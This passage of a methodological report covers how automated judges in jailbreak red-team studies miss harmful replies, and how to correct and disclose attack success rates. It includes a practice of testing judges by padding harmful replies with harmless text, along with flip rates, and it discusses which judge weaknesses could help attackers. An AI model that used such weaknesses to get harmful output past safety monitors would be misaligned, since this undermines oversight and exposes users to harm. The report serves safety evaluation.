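The raw rate is too low if misses outnumber false alarms and too high if false alarms outnumber misses. The balance shifts with prevalence, since rarer harm means fewer harmful transcripts to miss and more benign ones to flag. The two errors cancel when

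prevalence = false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + false-negative rate)

For the judge in the running example, this is 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 37.5), or 2.2%. At the example's prevalence of 5.12%, the judge's raw rate of 4% is too low. On a safer target model with a prevalence of 0.5%, the same judge would report about 1.2%, more than twice the true rate, and would still miss 37.5% of the harmful transcripts.

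Said and Sani call their success rates conservative lower bounds because of the 26 misses. This is probably right for the study as a whole, since scaling the experts' labels up to all 1,440 replies gives a true rate of about 71%, compared with the reported 64.8%. But misses alone don't make every rate in a study a lower bound, because a judge also flags some safe replies. This judge's two kinds of error cancel when about 49% of replies are unsafe. If its error rates were the same in every condition, it overstated the rate in the several conditions where the reported rate was below 49%. For Claude answering future-tense requests in Hausa, the judge called 23.3% of replies unsafe, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true rate of about 14% under the same assumption. The formula is too rough to correct groups of 60 replies, however. It gives 107% for Gemini 3 Pro on past-tense requests in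 English, where the judge flagged 91.7%.

| What people checked | What the study reports | Relation to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge's raw rate | Unknown |
| All flagged transcripts | Confirmed findings only | Lower bound |
| All discarded transcripts | Flagged transcripts plus misses found | Upper bound |
| Random samples of both | Weighted estimate | Estimate with an interval |

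The table assumes that the human labels are correct. In Franco's study, other models checked the replies, so the rates are lower bounds only if the replies those models confirmed as harmful are in fact harmful.

Red-team studies rarely use the third design, because it requires reading every discarded transcript, which defeats the purpose of triage. Authors more often call their result an upper bound because their judge flags too readily, as the HarmBench classifier did on Gao's replies. But a judge that over-flags on one set can still miss many harmful replies on another, and the result is then no longer an upper bound.

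Lower bounds also can't be used to rank models. On the shared attack methods, Franco confirmed 1,282 jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and 902 of Opus 4.8, and ranked Fable 5.1 as less robust. Opus 4.8 also gave about 12,600 non-empty replies that the scorer did not flag. If 3% of those were harmful and the scorer had missed nothing from Fable 5.1, the two models would have about the same number of jailbreaks. The scorer's false-negative rate on Opus 4.8 would then be 30%, lower than in the running example.

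An equal miss rate for every model would preserve the ranking, but Franco changed scorers partway through. For the tree-search attack, which tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the most promising, Qwen3.7 Max scored the replies of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the attacking model scored its own attempts against Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the flags for Fable 5.1, compared with 54.4% for Opus 4.8 and 59.9% for Fable 5. A scorer whose flags are nearly always confirmed may be stricter about what it flags, and so miss more harmful replies. Fable 5.1's lead over the others could then be even larger than reported.

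### What institutes and benchmark operators publish

Safety institutes and benchmark operators have larger labelling budgets than most academic authors, but they don't always publish figures on what a judge missed.

| Exercise | Did people label replies that the judge passed? | Published figures on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing in ten languages | Yes, all of them | Full counts for 800 Japanese replies, and only combined error rates for most other languages |
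| MLCommons' AILuminate | Yes, on practice prompts | None in Ghosh and colleagues' account |
| UK AI Security Institute's transcript review | Spot checks only | None |
| Franco's tests for the Italian institute | No systematic sample | None |

The joint exercise came closest to full disclosure. People labelled every reply, so the participants could have published a two-by-two table for each language without any more labelling.

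MLCommons keeps its evaluator confidential, but it could publish the evaluator's error rates and the counts behind them without revealing which models the evaluator uses or how it combines them. Error rates for each language or type of harm are more sensitive because they might show attackers where a judge is weak, especially if a deployed product uses the same judge as a filter. In that case, an organisation could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to outside auditors.

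Developers' own documents can leave out even simpler figures, such as the number of harmful responses missing from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2.

Missed transcripts distort a developer's reported attack success rate more when that rate is low. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 attacks on a new model. The judge flags 80 replies and reviewers confirm 60, so the developer reports a success rate of 0.3%. If reviewers then read 500 of the 19,920 discarded replies and find them all benign, there could still be up to about 120 misses by the rule of three, which would make the true rate 0.9%. To show that the true rate is at most twice the reported one, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 discarded replies without finding a miss. They would have to read far more to show that a model with a reported rate of 0.3% is safer than one with a reported rate of 0.4%.

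### What the reporting checklists ask for

Two of the judge studies described earlier end with advice on reporting. Bin Safi proposes eight items that studies should report, at minimum, with any jailbreak rate. Studies should give the judge's exact version, its total and active parameter counts, how many times it graded each reply, and how they combined the votes. They should also report how many replies each judge put in each class, next to any accuracy or kappa, and give the compliance rate alongside the non-refusal rate. The list also includes the full wording of the rubric and each judge's noise floor, meaning how much its labels vary by chance.

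These disclosures would have shown, for example, which GPT model judged the human-labelled sample in *MultiBreak*. But Bin Safi designed the list to be free to apply, so it can't replace human labels, and a judge that passes every check can still miss a third of the harmful replies.

Gao recommends four practices for papers that report an attack success rate:

1. Name the judge, and give its precision and recall on a human-labelled part of the same data.
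2. Report the success rate multiplied by the judge's precision alongside the raw rate.
3. Attack the judge at least once by adding harmless text around harmful replies, and report how often its verdict flips.
4. Prefer a trained classifier to a prompted chat model, while remembering that attackers can target a classifier whose weights are public.

Only the human-labelled data in the first practice can measure misses, and only if it includes replies that the judge passed.

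Multiplying by precision removes false alarms and leaves the misses where they were, as Gao acknowledges. For Qwen2.5-7B, which flagged 8.4% of the replies, the correction lowers the rate to 7.9%, when the human labels give 45%. Dividing by recall supplies the missing part:

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

With a recall of 0.174, the formula gives 0.084 × 0.94 ÷ 0.174, or 45%. In the running example, it gives 4% × 0.8 ÷ 0.625, which is the correct 5.12%. The formula is exact when precision and recall are measured on the same transcripts as the reported rate. If they come from an older set, the result is subject to all the risks of reusing old error rates.

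The flip rate in the third practice is useful but easy to mistake for a miss rate. Gao measured it only on harmful replies that the judge had already caught, so it shows what share of those replies an attacker might get past the judge, not what share of all harmful replies the judge misses without an attack. The rate ranged from 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier to 100% for the smallest chat model.

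The fourth practice is based on a comparison with small chat models, so a team choosing between a classifier and a current frontier model would have to test both on its own transcripts.

### A model disclosure for the running example

A complete disclosure fits in two tables. The example disclosure below uses the running example's 10,000 transcripts and the earlier stratified sample of 500. All the figures are invented.

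| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact version, full prompt, cut-off, and confirmation that it read whole transcripts, including tool calls |
| Rubric | Full text, fixed before sampling; usable partial compliance counts as harmful |
| Flagged transcripts | 400, of which reviewers confirmed 320 as harmful and cleared 80 |
| Discard pile | 9,600 |
| Sample | 500 discarded transcripts, drawn at random within three strata, with the numbers fixed in advance from an earlier exercise |
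| Readers | Unaware of the judge's verdicts; first readers called 24 transcripts harmful, and second readers confirmed 19 |
| Check on readers | They recognised 96 of 100 confirmed findings mixed into the sample |
| Estimated misses | 193 (95% interval 124 to 365) |
| False-negative rate | 38% (28% to 53%) |
| Elusion rate | 2.0% (1.3% to 3.8%) |
| Attack success rate | 3.2% confirmed; 5.1% with estimated misses (4.4% to 6.9%) |
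| Not measured | Miss rates for individual languages; harm that appears only in images or sound |

The second table gives the strata, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Stratum | Discarded | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses | Confirmed findings | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 7,000 | 223 | 1 | 31 (1 to 173) | 210 | 13% (0.5% to 45%) |
| Non-English | 2,000 | 197 | 10 | 102 (49 to 183) | 67 | 60% (42% to 73%) |
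| Long | 600 | 80 | 8 | 60 (27 to 113) | 43 | 58% (39% to 72%) |

The interval for the total replaces the less reliable 96 to 290 given earlier. It starts from the exact interval for each stratum:

lower end = total − √(sum of (estimate − lower end for the stratum)²)

upper end = total + √(sum of (upper end for the stratum − estimate)²)

For the upper end, the distances are about 142, 81 and 53 misses. The square root of the sum of their squares is 172, and adding this to 193 gives 365. The result is lopsided, as it should be, because the 7,000 short English transcripts could contain many more misses than the one miss found in the sample suggests.

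The miss rates for individual strata matter as much as the overall 38%, which doesn't show how the rate differs between types of transcript. The second table shows that the judge probably misses more than half of the harmful transcripts that are long or not in English, while its miss rate on short English ones could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half.

The check on the readers lets others adjust the estimate for harmful transcripts the readers overlooked. If readers recognise 96% of harmful transcripts, the estimate rises from 193 misses to about 201. The true adjustment may be larger, because the 100 findings mixed into the sample were ones the judge had caught, and the transcripts it missed may be harder for people to recognise too.

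A team can release its labels without releasing any harmful text. Said and Sani withheld the models' replies for safety reasons, and Gao published only aggregate results. Bin Safi released the label files, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* describes tables that have a row for each reply but omit the text of the prompts and replies. For a triage audit, each row would need the stratum, the judge's score and verdict, the chance of selection, and every reader's label before and after adjudication. Anyone with such a file can recalculate the rates, try another cut-off within the sampled data, or correct a wrong denominator without working backwards from rounded percentages.
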